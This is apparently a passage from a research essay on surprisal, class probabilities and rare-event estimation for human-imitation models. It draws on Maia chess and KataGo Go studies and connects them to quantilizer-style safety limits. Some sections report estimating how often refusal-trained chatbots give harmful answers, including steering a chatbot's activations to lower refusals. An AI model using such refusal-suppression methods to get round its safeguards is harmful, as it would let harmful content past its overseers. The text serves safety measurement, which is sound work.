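The comparison should also account for how much earlier text the model has to work from. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models to show that distant parts of an English text carry information about each other. A late step in a plan may therefore be easier to predict than an early one, so a fair test would compare each step with human steps at a similar stage.

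### Strange plans with ordinary surprisal

Excess surprisal can mislead even with the right comparison. The all-usual plan has 22 nats less surprisal than expected, or 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, and someone who did nothing unusual in 100 steps would be rare. A test for forged records should treat such low surprisal as suspicious, but a limit on dangerous actions might reasonably ignore it.

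Image models show why low surprisal can matter. Nalisnick and other researchers found that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. Yet the images it generated never looked like house numbers. A rule that flagged only improbable images would have let the house-number photographs through.

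Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flagged images whose average surprisal was too high or too low. Their test detected 42% of the house-number batches when each batch had two images. When each had ten, it detected all of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of the batches of familiar images.

The same test failed when strange images had ordinary surprisal. A model called PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, was trained on pictures of clothing. The test flagged every batch of ten handwritten digits but only about 1% of batches of printed letters, even with 25 images in each. Under that model, letters and clothes had almost exactly the same distribution of surprisal, so no threshold on surprisal could have separated them.

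Plans can have the same problem. Suppose the ten unusual steps in the main example fall on every tenth step. This plan has a surprisal of 32.5 nats, like every other plan with ten unusual steps, but most people would suspect that something had arranged the spacing.

Randomness deficiency, a stricter notion from the theory of algorithmic randomness, takes such patterns into account. It is the plan's surprisal, measured in bits, minus the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the plan when given the model:

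deficiency = −log₂ P(plan) − length of shortest program

For most plans that the model generates, the shortest program is about as long as the surprisal, so the deficiency is small. The regular plan has a surprisal of 46.9 bits. If a 20-bit program can express "every tenth step", the plan's deficiency is about 27 bits. The chance that the model generates a plan with a deficiency of k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ, because the number of short programs is limited. For 27 bits, this limit is about one in 130 million.

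Deficiency can also reflect a plan's result. If the result is rare and a short program can recognise it, the plan can be described more briefly using that program. However, no general method can find the shortest program that describes a plan. A compression program gives an upper limit on the shortest program's length, and therefore a lower limit on the deficiency, but it exploits only the kinds of pattern its designers provided for. With such a program, ten scattered steps that together crash a market would look random unless its designers had included a check for crashes.

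## Is the probability that of one exact plan, or of every plan with the same result?

There are usually a great many ways to reach the same result. Suppose a plan has 10³⁰ versions that differ only in their wording or in the order of unimportant steps, and a model gives each version a probability of 10⁻³³. Nobody would ever see any particular version, but together they have a probability of

10³⁰ × 10⁻³³ = 10⁻³

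so the model generates one of them about once in a thousand tries. This total is a class probability, the combined probability of all plans that share a described feature or result.

Even ordinary activities can have a very large number of versions. A trader who buys 30 different shares in a day can do so in about 2.7 × 10³² orders. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to buying those 30 shares, and every order is equally likely, then each order has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁶.

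### Describing the class

The same day's trading fits many descriptions, each with its own probability. With the invented numbers used earlier for the stock trader, they might be:

| Description of what the trader did | Class probability |
|---|---|
| Bought these 30 shares in this exact order | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Bought these 30 shares | 0.001 |
| Bought a broad mix of shares | 0.12 |
| Bought shares | 0.149 |

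None of these is the true probability of the trader's plan. A broader description always gives a probability at least as high, so someone who chooses the description after seeing the plan can make the plan look more ordinary by broadening it or stranger by narrowing it. For example, "crashed the market or held cash" has a probability of 0.501, almost all of it from holding cash. For a safety limit, the class should contain every plan that leads to the harm in question and no others. Class probabilities are also the right ones to use for quantilizers, because their guarantee covers sets of harmful actions.

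Researchers often have to settle for a rough description. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used three measures to study how often chatbots give instructions for making dangerous substances: the probability of a single exact sentence of instructions, the probability of a key word in that sentence given the words before it, and the share of sampled answers that contained the key word anywhere.

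Measuring the probability of the exact sentence, or of the key word within it, takes little compute because it requires no sampling. But the probability of the exact sentence excludes sentences that list the same ingredients in a different order. Sampling answers and counting those that contain the key word includes these variants, but it takes far more compute and would also count a refusal that mentioned the ingredient as a warning.

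### When the world responds

If a class of plans is defined by its result, its probability also depends on how the world responds to the actions. Suppose the human-imitation model gives a probability of 0.001 to a trader placing a very large sell order. In a calm market the order causes a crash one time in a hundred, and in a nervous market one time in two. The probability that the trader causes a crash this way is then 0.00001 in the calm market and 0.0005 in the nervous one, although the model is the same in both.

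To calculate the probability of a result, one multiplies the model's probability for each action by the environment's probability for each response, then adds up the products for every sequence that ends in that result. This also requires a model of the environment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues suggest using a simulated user to estimate the chance that a conversation with a chatbot ends in harm (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). Any error in the simulation would carry over into the estimate.

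Even for a single reply, the probability of a class depends heavily on the situation. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the chatbots. One request asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that the chatbot Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to it with probability 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, and to the worst of its 25 rewordings with probability 0.19, about 200,000 times as high. A class probability therefore has to be given for a stated situation, or as an average over a stated mixture of situations.

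### Counting by repeated sampling

Nobody can list 10³⁰ versions of a plan and add up their probabilities. But one can sample plans from the model and count how many belong to the class, which requires only a test for membership. If the class has probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples belongs to it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001, the chance of finding at least one example is 9.5% after 100 samples, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. Measuring p accurately takes many more samples than finding one example. A standard error of 10% of p requires about 100 examples, or 100,000 samples. If k samples contain no examples, p could still be as high as about 3/k at 95% confidence.

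Angell and colleagues applied repeated sampling to five chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They first had each chatbot answer 313 such requests by choosing the most probable token at every step. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When the researchers then sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo.

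Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with this many samples even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests. The increases therefore probably include some false alarms, and nobody can measure a class much rarer than the judge's error rate.

### Estimating rarer classes

When p is well below 1/k, the k samples will probably contain no examples of the class, and the result looks the same whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling instead samples from a different model, called the proposal, in which the class is more common. It corrects for the change by weighting each example by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

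Suppose half of the proposal's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model. About 250 of 500 samples will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated probability of a harmful answer under the original model is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples directly from the original model would probably have produced no harmful answers.

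Angell and colleagues made their proposals by adding a fixed pattern to a chatbot's internal activity that made it less likely to refuse. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. But the comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to check probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, such as the 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Phi-4.

The method can also fail without warning. If the proposal rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model produces fairly often, most runs will miss it and give too low an estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that the few examples that turn up can have such large weights that the estimate becomes unstable.

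In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a proposal. They repeatedly shift their sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model outputs a given token when fed random text. The class was thus the set of all inputs that lead to that token. They used three small language models that always choose the most probable next token. To check the estimates, they found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion). They then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

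Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs leading to the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split the model's internal activity into two parts, treated them as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs to create billions of artificial cases, so it did not need to find an input that led to the token. Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve did barely better than always giving the same estimate.

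This ranking depended partly on the scoring. Importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Under that rule, QLD was the strongest of the older methods. Importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

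Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that breaks a rare event into more common stages. If one in ten cases passes each stage, one in a billion passes all nine. This method was closer to the truth on average than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD still scored better when underestimates were heavily penalised, so it may suit someone who mainly fears missing a dangerous behaviour. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because they come from 4.3 billion runs, in which a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times.

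Wu and Hilton point out that searching for examples cannot always work. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. Finding an input that gives a particular number is practically impossible, but estimating that number's probability is easy if one treats the output as random. They also acknowledge that single tokens are a poor stand-in for the behaviour people worry about, such as forming and carrying out a plan. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) begins to address whole texts by repeatedly regenerating parts of a text to explore unusual ones.

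### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict the worst result among tens of thousands of requests after testing only a few hundred. For each tested request, they measured the probability that the chatbot would produce the unwanted behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale and extended the line to larger numbers of requests.

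They tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts for the single exact sentence were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000.

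A smaller experiment used the broader class of answers that contained the key word anywhere, and sampled at least 100 answers per request. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but this test was easier because the probabilities had to be high enough to show up in a few hundred samples. The straight line also did not fit the results for some substances.

All these forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the chatbot, and such attackers could find requests far worse than the line predicts.

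### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Researchers have also used repeated sampling to find out what language models can do. They give a model k tries at each problem and count the problem as solved if any try succeeds, a measure called pass@k. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a model this way on a set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one try each and 56% with 250 tries each.

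If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed per try, 250 tries would have fixed nearly all of them. So the model must have had a much lower chance on many of the faults, and an average success rate doesn't show how widely class probabilities vary from problem to problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute about such numbers with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct attempts more likely. On the mathematics tests, they compared each trained model with its base model, which was purely predictive. The results are therefore relevant to human-imitation models, which are also purely predictive.

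The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

For example, a base model might solve problem A on 20% of tries and problem B on 1%. Training might then raise the chance on A to 90% but cut the chance on B to 0.01%.

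| Tries per problem | Average solved by the base model | Average solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. They checked that the base model was not just guessing. Among the hardest solvable problems in one set, the base model answered 25 correctly, and for 24 of these at least one try had sound reasoning. They also found that the trained model's solutions had low surprisal per token under the base model, though they checked only two problems. In contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every number of tries.

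One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposes counting a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. Tries that reach the right answer and tries that reach it by correct reasoning are different classes, so training can affect their probabilities differently.

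Other replies tracked individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had not solved in 256 tries became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so the total can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. A model trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries solved more problems within 256 tries than the base model did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

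Ordinary training can also make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a training method designed to prevent this, and most of the method's advantage over ordinary training came from avoiding those losses. The test covered only one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

The dispute continued into late 2026. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in performance with one try brings a loss with many tries, but it also cites work in which longer training kept the trained model ahead. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final choice of output rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports Yue and colleagues, but only for arithmetic.

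Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of k, the number of tries. A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. A claim that the base model "would not produce" a solution must therefore specify a number of tries. A model with about a 1% chance of success per try can still fail 256 times in a row.

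Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on a single try from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. With 256 tries, the base model has a 2.5% chance of success and the trained model is almost certain to succeed, so the solution looks new. With 100,000 tries, both are almost certain to succeed, so the base model seems to have had the solution all along. In both cases, training made the whole class of successful plans 1,000 times as likely on each try.

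### Coverage

Theorists have tried to work out how much probability a base model must give to good answers before further training or repeated sampling can find them. They call this property coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a ratio:

coverage coefficient = largest value of target(answer) / base(answer)

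The target is the distribution over answers that training aims for. A large coefficient means that the base model gives some of the target's answers far too little probability. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the base model to get a good one by chance.

In the example of 10³⁰ versions, a target that spreads its probability equally over all of them gives each one a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The base model gives each one 10⁻³³, so the coefficient is 1,000, the inverse of the one-in-a-thousand class probability. If the target put all its probability on one exact version, the coefficient would be 10³³.

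Foster and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of language model, the search needs many samples when coverage is poor. Any training method that learns from a reasonable number of scored answers must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the coefficient, up to a limit set by how far the training lets the model move from its base. Better exploration can reduce the number of answers that need scoring, but it can't lower this minimum number of samples.

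A base model can cover each token well but still cover whole answers poorly. Foster and colleagues note that the target may be at most twice as likely as the base model to choose any token, yet 2ᴴ times as likely to produce some complete answer of H tokens. For 100 tokens, that is 1.3 × 10³⁰ times as likely. They show that exploring token by token can sometimes avoid effort on that scale, but only if the ideal behaviour has a suitably simple form at each step.

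*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict measure that allows for a few badly covered answers. This measure is the share of the target's answers that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. The paper proves that taking the best of about N samples works well if this share is small and badly if it is large.

A model's coverage does not always improve or worsen with the average log loss used in training. In one experiment, a model's predictions kept improving on average while its coverage got worse. In another, longer answers increased the total divergence between the model and its training data but did not harm coverage.

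A model with good coverage can still give rare actions the wrong probability. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that learns how often a rare event happens from records in which it never occurs, and so gives the event a probability of zero. If the event happens once in 10,000 times, the model still covers 99.99% of cases. That is fine for producing ordinary good answers, but the model is no use to someone who wants the probability of that event.

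### Model frequencies and human frequencies

All these methods estimate how often a model produces something, which may differ greatly from how often people do, partly because a model's small errors accumulate. Suppose solving a problem takes 500 steps and the model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each. It then succeeds only 0.7% of the time, even if it imitates someone who checks their work and nearly always succeeds. The class probability is low because of the model's errors, so it is poor evidence of how rare the solution is among people.

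For common classes of plans, one can check the model by counting. If 12% of recorded traders buy a broad mix of shares, about 12% of the model's sampled plans should too. If people produce a class of plan only once in a million times, finding 100 human examples for a similar check would take about 100 million recorded plans. Few activities have that many records, so the model's probabilities for the rarest classes usually go unchecked.

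## Whose behaviour is the probability about, everyone's or an expert's?

The probability of an action depends on whose choices are counted, even if the count is perfect. Two of the original Maia's nine chess networks illustrate this. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested the networks on three groups of players with different chess ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The network for players rated around 1100 ranked the human's move first in 51.5% of positions from the weakest group, but in only 45.9% from the strongest. The network for players rated around 1900 did so in 48.5% of positions from the weakest group and 53.2% from the strongest.

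### The reference-class problem

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can differ between them. A 50-year-old has one chance of dying within a year as a member of the general population, another as a smoker, and another as a smoker who runs marathons. All three figures can be accurate for the same person.

Many philosophers see this as a defect of the theory that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that rival theories share it, including versions of the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. Hájek proposes treating all probability as conditional. "The probability of move 37" is then incomplete, like "the distance to Seoul", until someone adds whose choice it was. The different figures no longer contradict each other, but people still have to decide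 which one to act on.

Whose behaviour to use depends on the purpose. A chess website looking for cheats should compare a player with others of the same rating, because a move that is routine for a grandmaster may be suspicious from a beginner. Someone who wants to know whether a move was original should compare it with what the strongest players do.

### Averaging over groups

A population-average prior is the model's distribution over actions when it has no information about who is acting. It is a weighted sum of the distributions for the separate groups:

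P(a) = w₁ × P₁(a) + w₂ × P₂(a) + …

Each weight w is the group's share of the recorded choices, so people who play more often count for more.

Suppose experts make one in 1,000 of the recorded choices. In a certain kind of position they choose a particular move 20% of the time, and everyone else chooses it one time in a million. The population average is

0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,000. This describes neither group. It is a thousand times too low for experts and 200 times too high for everyone else.

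Now suppose a player makes ten such moves in a row. After the first, a model that updates its estimate of who is playing should raise the probability that the player is an expert from 0.1% to 99.5%. This is because, out of a million choices, experts make 1,000 and pick this move 200 times, while everyone else picks it about once. The second expert move is then no longer surprising. A model that treats each move separately assigns the population-average probability every time.

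| | Model that infers who is playing | Model that treats each move afresh |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Second move | 0.199 | 0.0002 |
| Each later move | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| All ten moves | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Total surprisal | 23.0 nats | 85.1 nats |

The second model's answer would be right if a different stranger made each of the ten moves. When one person makes all ten, it is wrong by a factor of about 10²⁷, although both models give the same, correct probability for the first move.

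### How much can a label add?

An expert-conditioned prior is the model's distribution when it has the information that the player is an expert. With that label, the ten-move plan has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. This is 1,000 times the figure from the model that infers who is playing, and no plan can gain more than that. The population average includes the experts' contribution, so for any plan

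P(plan) ≥ w × P(plan | expert)

and dividing both sides by w × P(plan) gives

P(plan | expert) / P(plan) ≤ 1/w

With w = 0.001, the limit is a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats of surprisal. It is the same for a plan of ten moves or ten thousand, because the model has to infer only once that the player is an expert. In the example, the first move accounts for nearly all of the 6.9 nats. The limit also applies to the probability of a class of plans, since it holds for every plan in the class.

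The label of a rarer group can raise an action's log-probability by more. The limit is 13.8 nats for a group that makes one in a million of the choices, and 22.8 nats for one person among eight billion who each make an equal share. A label can lower the log-probability without limit. If experts never make a certain blunder, the "expert" label reduces its probability to zero.

None of this holds for a model that treats each move independently. In such a model, the label can add as much as 6.9 nats to the log-probability of each move, and the ten-move plan becomes about 10³⁰ times as likely.

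Real models fall somewhere between the two. Maia-2, the 2024 successor to the original Maia, takes the players' ratings and the current board as input, but no earlier moves. Apart from the ratings, its only evidence of skill is the position itself, which may be one that weak players seldom reach. Maia-3 also takes the previous seven positions. A language model takes all the preceding text that fits in its input, so it can adjust to a skilled author as the text goes on.

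### Inferring skill from real moves

Go players have discussed doing the same calculation with a real model. The open-source Go program KataGo has a human-imitation network that takes a player's rank as an input. In the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, a contributor suggested guessing an unknown player's rank by adding up the log probabilities the network gives the player's moves at each rank, then converting the totals into probabilities that sum to one. This method gives every rank the same starting weight.

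The contributor also suggested reducing the influence of extremely surprising moves, because the network may be unreliable on them. The worked example has this weakness, since its conclusion after one move depends on a one-in-a-million probability for non-experts, which would be very hard to measure. If the true probability were one in 10,000, the chance that the player is an expert would be 67% after the first move instead of 99.5%.

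The inference is much less certain with real games. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, trained seven simple models on seven bands of rating and assigned each game to the band whose model gave the moves the highest probability. After 16 half-moves (eight by each player), this method identified the right band for 31.7% of games, while guessing would be right for 14.3%. Players in neighbouring bands make many of the same moves, so most moves carry little information about skill.

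After 100 half-moves, the success rate fell to 26.8%, and for the strongest band from 43.3% to 15.3%. The additional moves could not have hurt if the models had been accurate. But these models predict each move from only the previous four and do not represent the board, so their errors probably accumulated once the games left familiar openings. Zhong and colleagues instead attribute the drop to beginners playing erratically and the best players departing from common patterns.

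### Chess models that take a rating

The original Maia used separate networks for each skill level, which made it harder to compare levels. The networks' errors were independent, so they might predict a good move at one level, a terrible one at the next and a good one again at the level above. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with skill in 1% of sampled positions for the original Maia and in 27% for Maia-2, which uses a single network for all levels.

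Maia-2 divides players into 11 rating categories, the highest of which contains everyone rated 2000 or more. It also takes the opponent's category as input, because people may play differently against someone much stronger or weaker. Such games are uncommon, so Tang and colleagues included extra ones in the training data. In their tests, Maia-2 ranked the human's move first 53.3% of the time, averaged over the three groups, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks.

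Maia-3 takes players' exact ratings instead of rating categories. It learned from blitz games (a few minutes per player) that people played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Monroe and colleagues tested it on 884,049 positions, and it ranked the human's move first in 57.1% of them, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. A smaller Maia-3 with the same number of parameters as Maia-2 scored 56.6%, so size explains little of the improvement.

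The improvement is largest for strong players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, compared the two models on rapid games, which are slower than blitz:

| Player's rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| 2800 and above | 48.5% | 58.0% |

Maia-2's broad top category may be part of the reason, since the model receives the same label for players rated 2100 and 2800. Monroe and colleagues found that using a larger network helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones, while giving it earlier positions helped most with weak players.

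### Who counts as the average player?

Most games on Lichess are between players of intermediate strength. To keep Maia-3 from learning mainly from those players, Monroe and colleagues sorted the games into 22 bins by the two players' average rating, with one bin for ratings below 600, one for ratings above 2600, and twenty 100-point bins in between. From each batch of 20,000 games, the training program took at most ten games from each bin.

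If every bin fills up, each supplies 1/22 of the training games, or 4.5%, however few people play at that level. Suppose the experts in the worked example had a bin to themselves. Their weight would rise from 0.001 to 0.045, and the population average for their favourite move would rise from 0.0002 to 0.009. This would make the move 45 times as likely for "the average human" without anyone playing differently. The expert label could then add at most 3.1 nats, down from 6.9.

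Resampling makes sense for a model that should work equally well at every level, but it makes the weights in any average over the training data a design choice. Because Maia-3 takes ratings as an input, a user can calculate a population average by running the model at many ratings and weighting the results. The weights could be the share of players at each rating or the share of games, and these give different averages.

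### Experts who calculate

Carlson's system, Matilda, adjusts Maia-3's predictions for strong players. It takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities, has the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each by looking ahead, and then changes their probabilities. Even for players rated above 3000, the 16 moves include the one the human played 99.7% of the time.

Matilda reduced the average log loss by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4.3% for those rated 2800 to 2900, 11.9% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 21.9% for those above 3000. The top group had only 105 players, and some of its gain came from rapid games, for which Maia-3 was not designed. The group's reduction on blitz games alone was 18.5%.

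For players rated above 3000, the average loss fell from 1.165 under Maia-3 to 0.910 under Matilda. If these figures are in nats, a typical sequence of forty moves by such a player is about 27,000 times as likely under Matilda as under Maia-3. This factor is larger than the expert label could add in the worked example, because a model that predicts experts poorly loses some probability at every move.

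More data on experts did not produce this gain by itself. In a smaller experiment, Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player had instead found the move Stockfish rated best. Very strong players calculate ahead, and a network that only recognises patterns gives too little probability to the moves they find that way.

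The correction makes the modelled expert more like an engine, which is right on average but wrong for the moves on which experts and engines differ. When players rated above 2800 chose a move other than the one Stockfish ranked first, Matilda predicted their moves about 4% worse than Maia-3 did.

Matilda can also condition on an individual player, using 32 numbers learned from that person's past games. For players rated above 2500, this reduced the loss by a further 0.4%, or about 0.2 nats over forty moves. The system learned from nearly 7,000 such players. If each were equally likely, naming the player could add up to 8.9 nats, so the actual gain is far below the limit once the model has the rating. The reduction was larger for weaker players, reaching 1.4% at ratings of 1000 to 1250. A new player's numbers start to improve the predictions after about 60 moves, but with only ten moves they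 make them worse.

### Ranks and years in Go

KataGo's human-imitation network, which its developers released in July 2024, can condition on amateur ranks from 20 kyu (near beginner) up to 1 kyu, then 1 dan to 9 dan. For professionals, it conditions on the year of the game, from 1800 to 2023. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* shows the network's predictions for one position at three ranks. At 20 kyu, the network predicts that Black will follow White's last stone. At 1 dan, it predicts one of several moves that make good local shape. At 9 dan, it predicts a strike at a specific weak point, and analysis confirms that this is among the best moves.

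In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) tested the network on 1,000 games at each amateur rank. With the matching rank as input, its top choice matched the human's move 40.0% of the time at 16 kyu, 47.4% at 1 kyu and 56.3% at 9 dan. For professionals, the figures were 55.5% on games from 2012 and 56.6% on games from 2022.

They also report the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the moves people played. It was 0.098 at 16 kyu and 0.247 at 9 dan, or average surprisals of 2.3 and 1.4 nats per move. Even when the model is given the correct rank, a weak player's ordinary game therefore has much more surprisal than a strong player's game of the same length, so a fixed limit on surprisal would mostly catch beginners.

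Even when the player's rank is known, the network's probabilities for that rank can be inaccurate. People, especially weak players, tend to reply near the opponent's last stone, but moves sampled from the network landed too far away. Hsueh and Ikeda corrected for this by raising the probabilities of nearby moves, and the matching rate at 16 kyu rose to 46.8%. In one game between 1-kyu players, the correction raised the probability of the human's move from 0.077 to 0.413. That move was a natural reply next to the last stone, so errors this large can affect ordinary moves.

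How a program uses the distribution also affects its strength. A program that always played the move most likely for an 8-kyu player won 82.5% of its games against GNU Go, which is about that rank. When it instead sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, it won 28%. Hsueh and Ikeda compare the first method to a majority vote. If six players in ten find a winning move, a program that follows the majority always finds it, so it plays better than a typical member of the group. Sampling should reproduce the group's strength if the model is accurate, but small errors add up and one terrible move can lose the game.

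The description "expert" also needs a date. The forum thread describes a sharp change in the network's predictions for professionals between 2017 and 2018, when professionals took up an early corner invasion that AI programs favoured. Anyone can give KataGo's network the position before AlphaGo's move 37 and compare the probability it assigns to that move for a professional in 2015 and for one in 2023.

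KataGo's release notes compare the network's output to a top player's first instinct, without reading ahead, and warn that it is less accurate for high dan players. Carlson's Go experiments support this. Adding search evaluations to the network's predictions made almost no difference for amateurs, but reduced the loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. Most of the earlier games predate AlphaGo, so the reduction cannot be entirely due to professionals learning moves from strong programs.

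### Asking a language model to be an expert

A language model has no input for a rating, so people describe in words the person they want it to imitate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes adding "extremely capable" to a prompt that already asks for a good person's plan, to get results like those of the best humans.

A purely predictive model continues such a prompt the way similar texts usually continue, and people who call themselves experts are not always experts. Suppose one author in 1,000 is an expert, all experts say so, and 1% of the other authors say so too. Then only 9% of those who claim to be experts are experts. In the earlier example, the claim would raise the probability of the expert move from 0.0002 to 0.018, a factor of about 90 instead of 1,000. By comparison, one real expert move raised the probability that the author was an expert to 99.5%. A sample of expert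 work in the prompt may therefore be better evidence than the word "expert".

A detailed prompt can change the probabilities much more than a label can. By the same argument as for a label, a prompt to a purely predictive model can raise a plan's log-probability by at most the prompt's own surprisal. A prompt of 20 tokens with 2 nats each could in principle add 40 nats to some plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that describing rarer and more capable people moves the model away from the behaviour that designers trust. The surprisal limit is consistent with this argument, although the essay includes no measurements.

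A skill label can also change a model's predicted moves without removing the chess information it encodes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. When they retrained only the network's last layer, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

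The experiment used positions that Maia-2 solves at high ratings, and the retraining used those solutions, so the result does not extend to moves the model never finds. For moves it does find, the result suggests that the rating selects among behaviours the network has already learned. Language models may do something similar. Jiao and colleagues cite studies in which models playing novices still reasoned like experts, and in which the quality of the imitation varied from model to model. Prompting a chatbot, rather than a purely predictive model, to act as an expert gives only the chatbot's version of an expert.

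### When the data contain few experts or none

The rarer a group is, the more its label can change the prediction, but the less data there is on what the group does. In the worked example, 100,000 recorded choices would include about 100 by experts, of which about 20 would be the move in question. That is enough to estimate the experts' 20% with a standard error of four percentage points. With 1,000 recorded choices, only about one would be by an expert, and there is an 82% chance that the move would never appear. The model would then have to extrapolate what experts do from other positions or from slightly weaker players.

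Records of top players can also include computer play. Carlson found that between 76% and 98% of the raw data for players rated above 3000 on Lichess came from chess engines or from accounts that the site had flagged, mostly for cheating. The proportion was 59–77% for players rated between 2900 and 3000, while data on ordinary club players contained almost none of either. A model trained on the unfiltered records would learn that the best humans play like machines, so moves that hardly any person would find could look probable for an expert.

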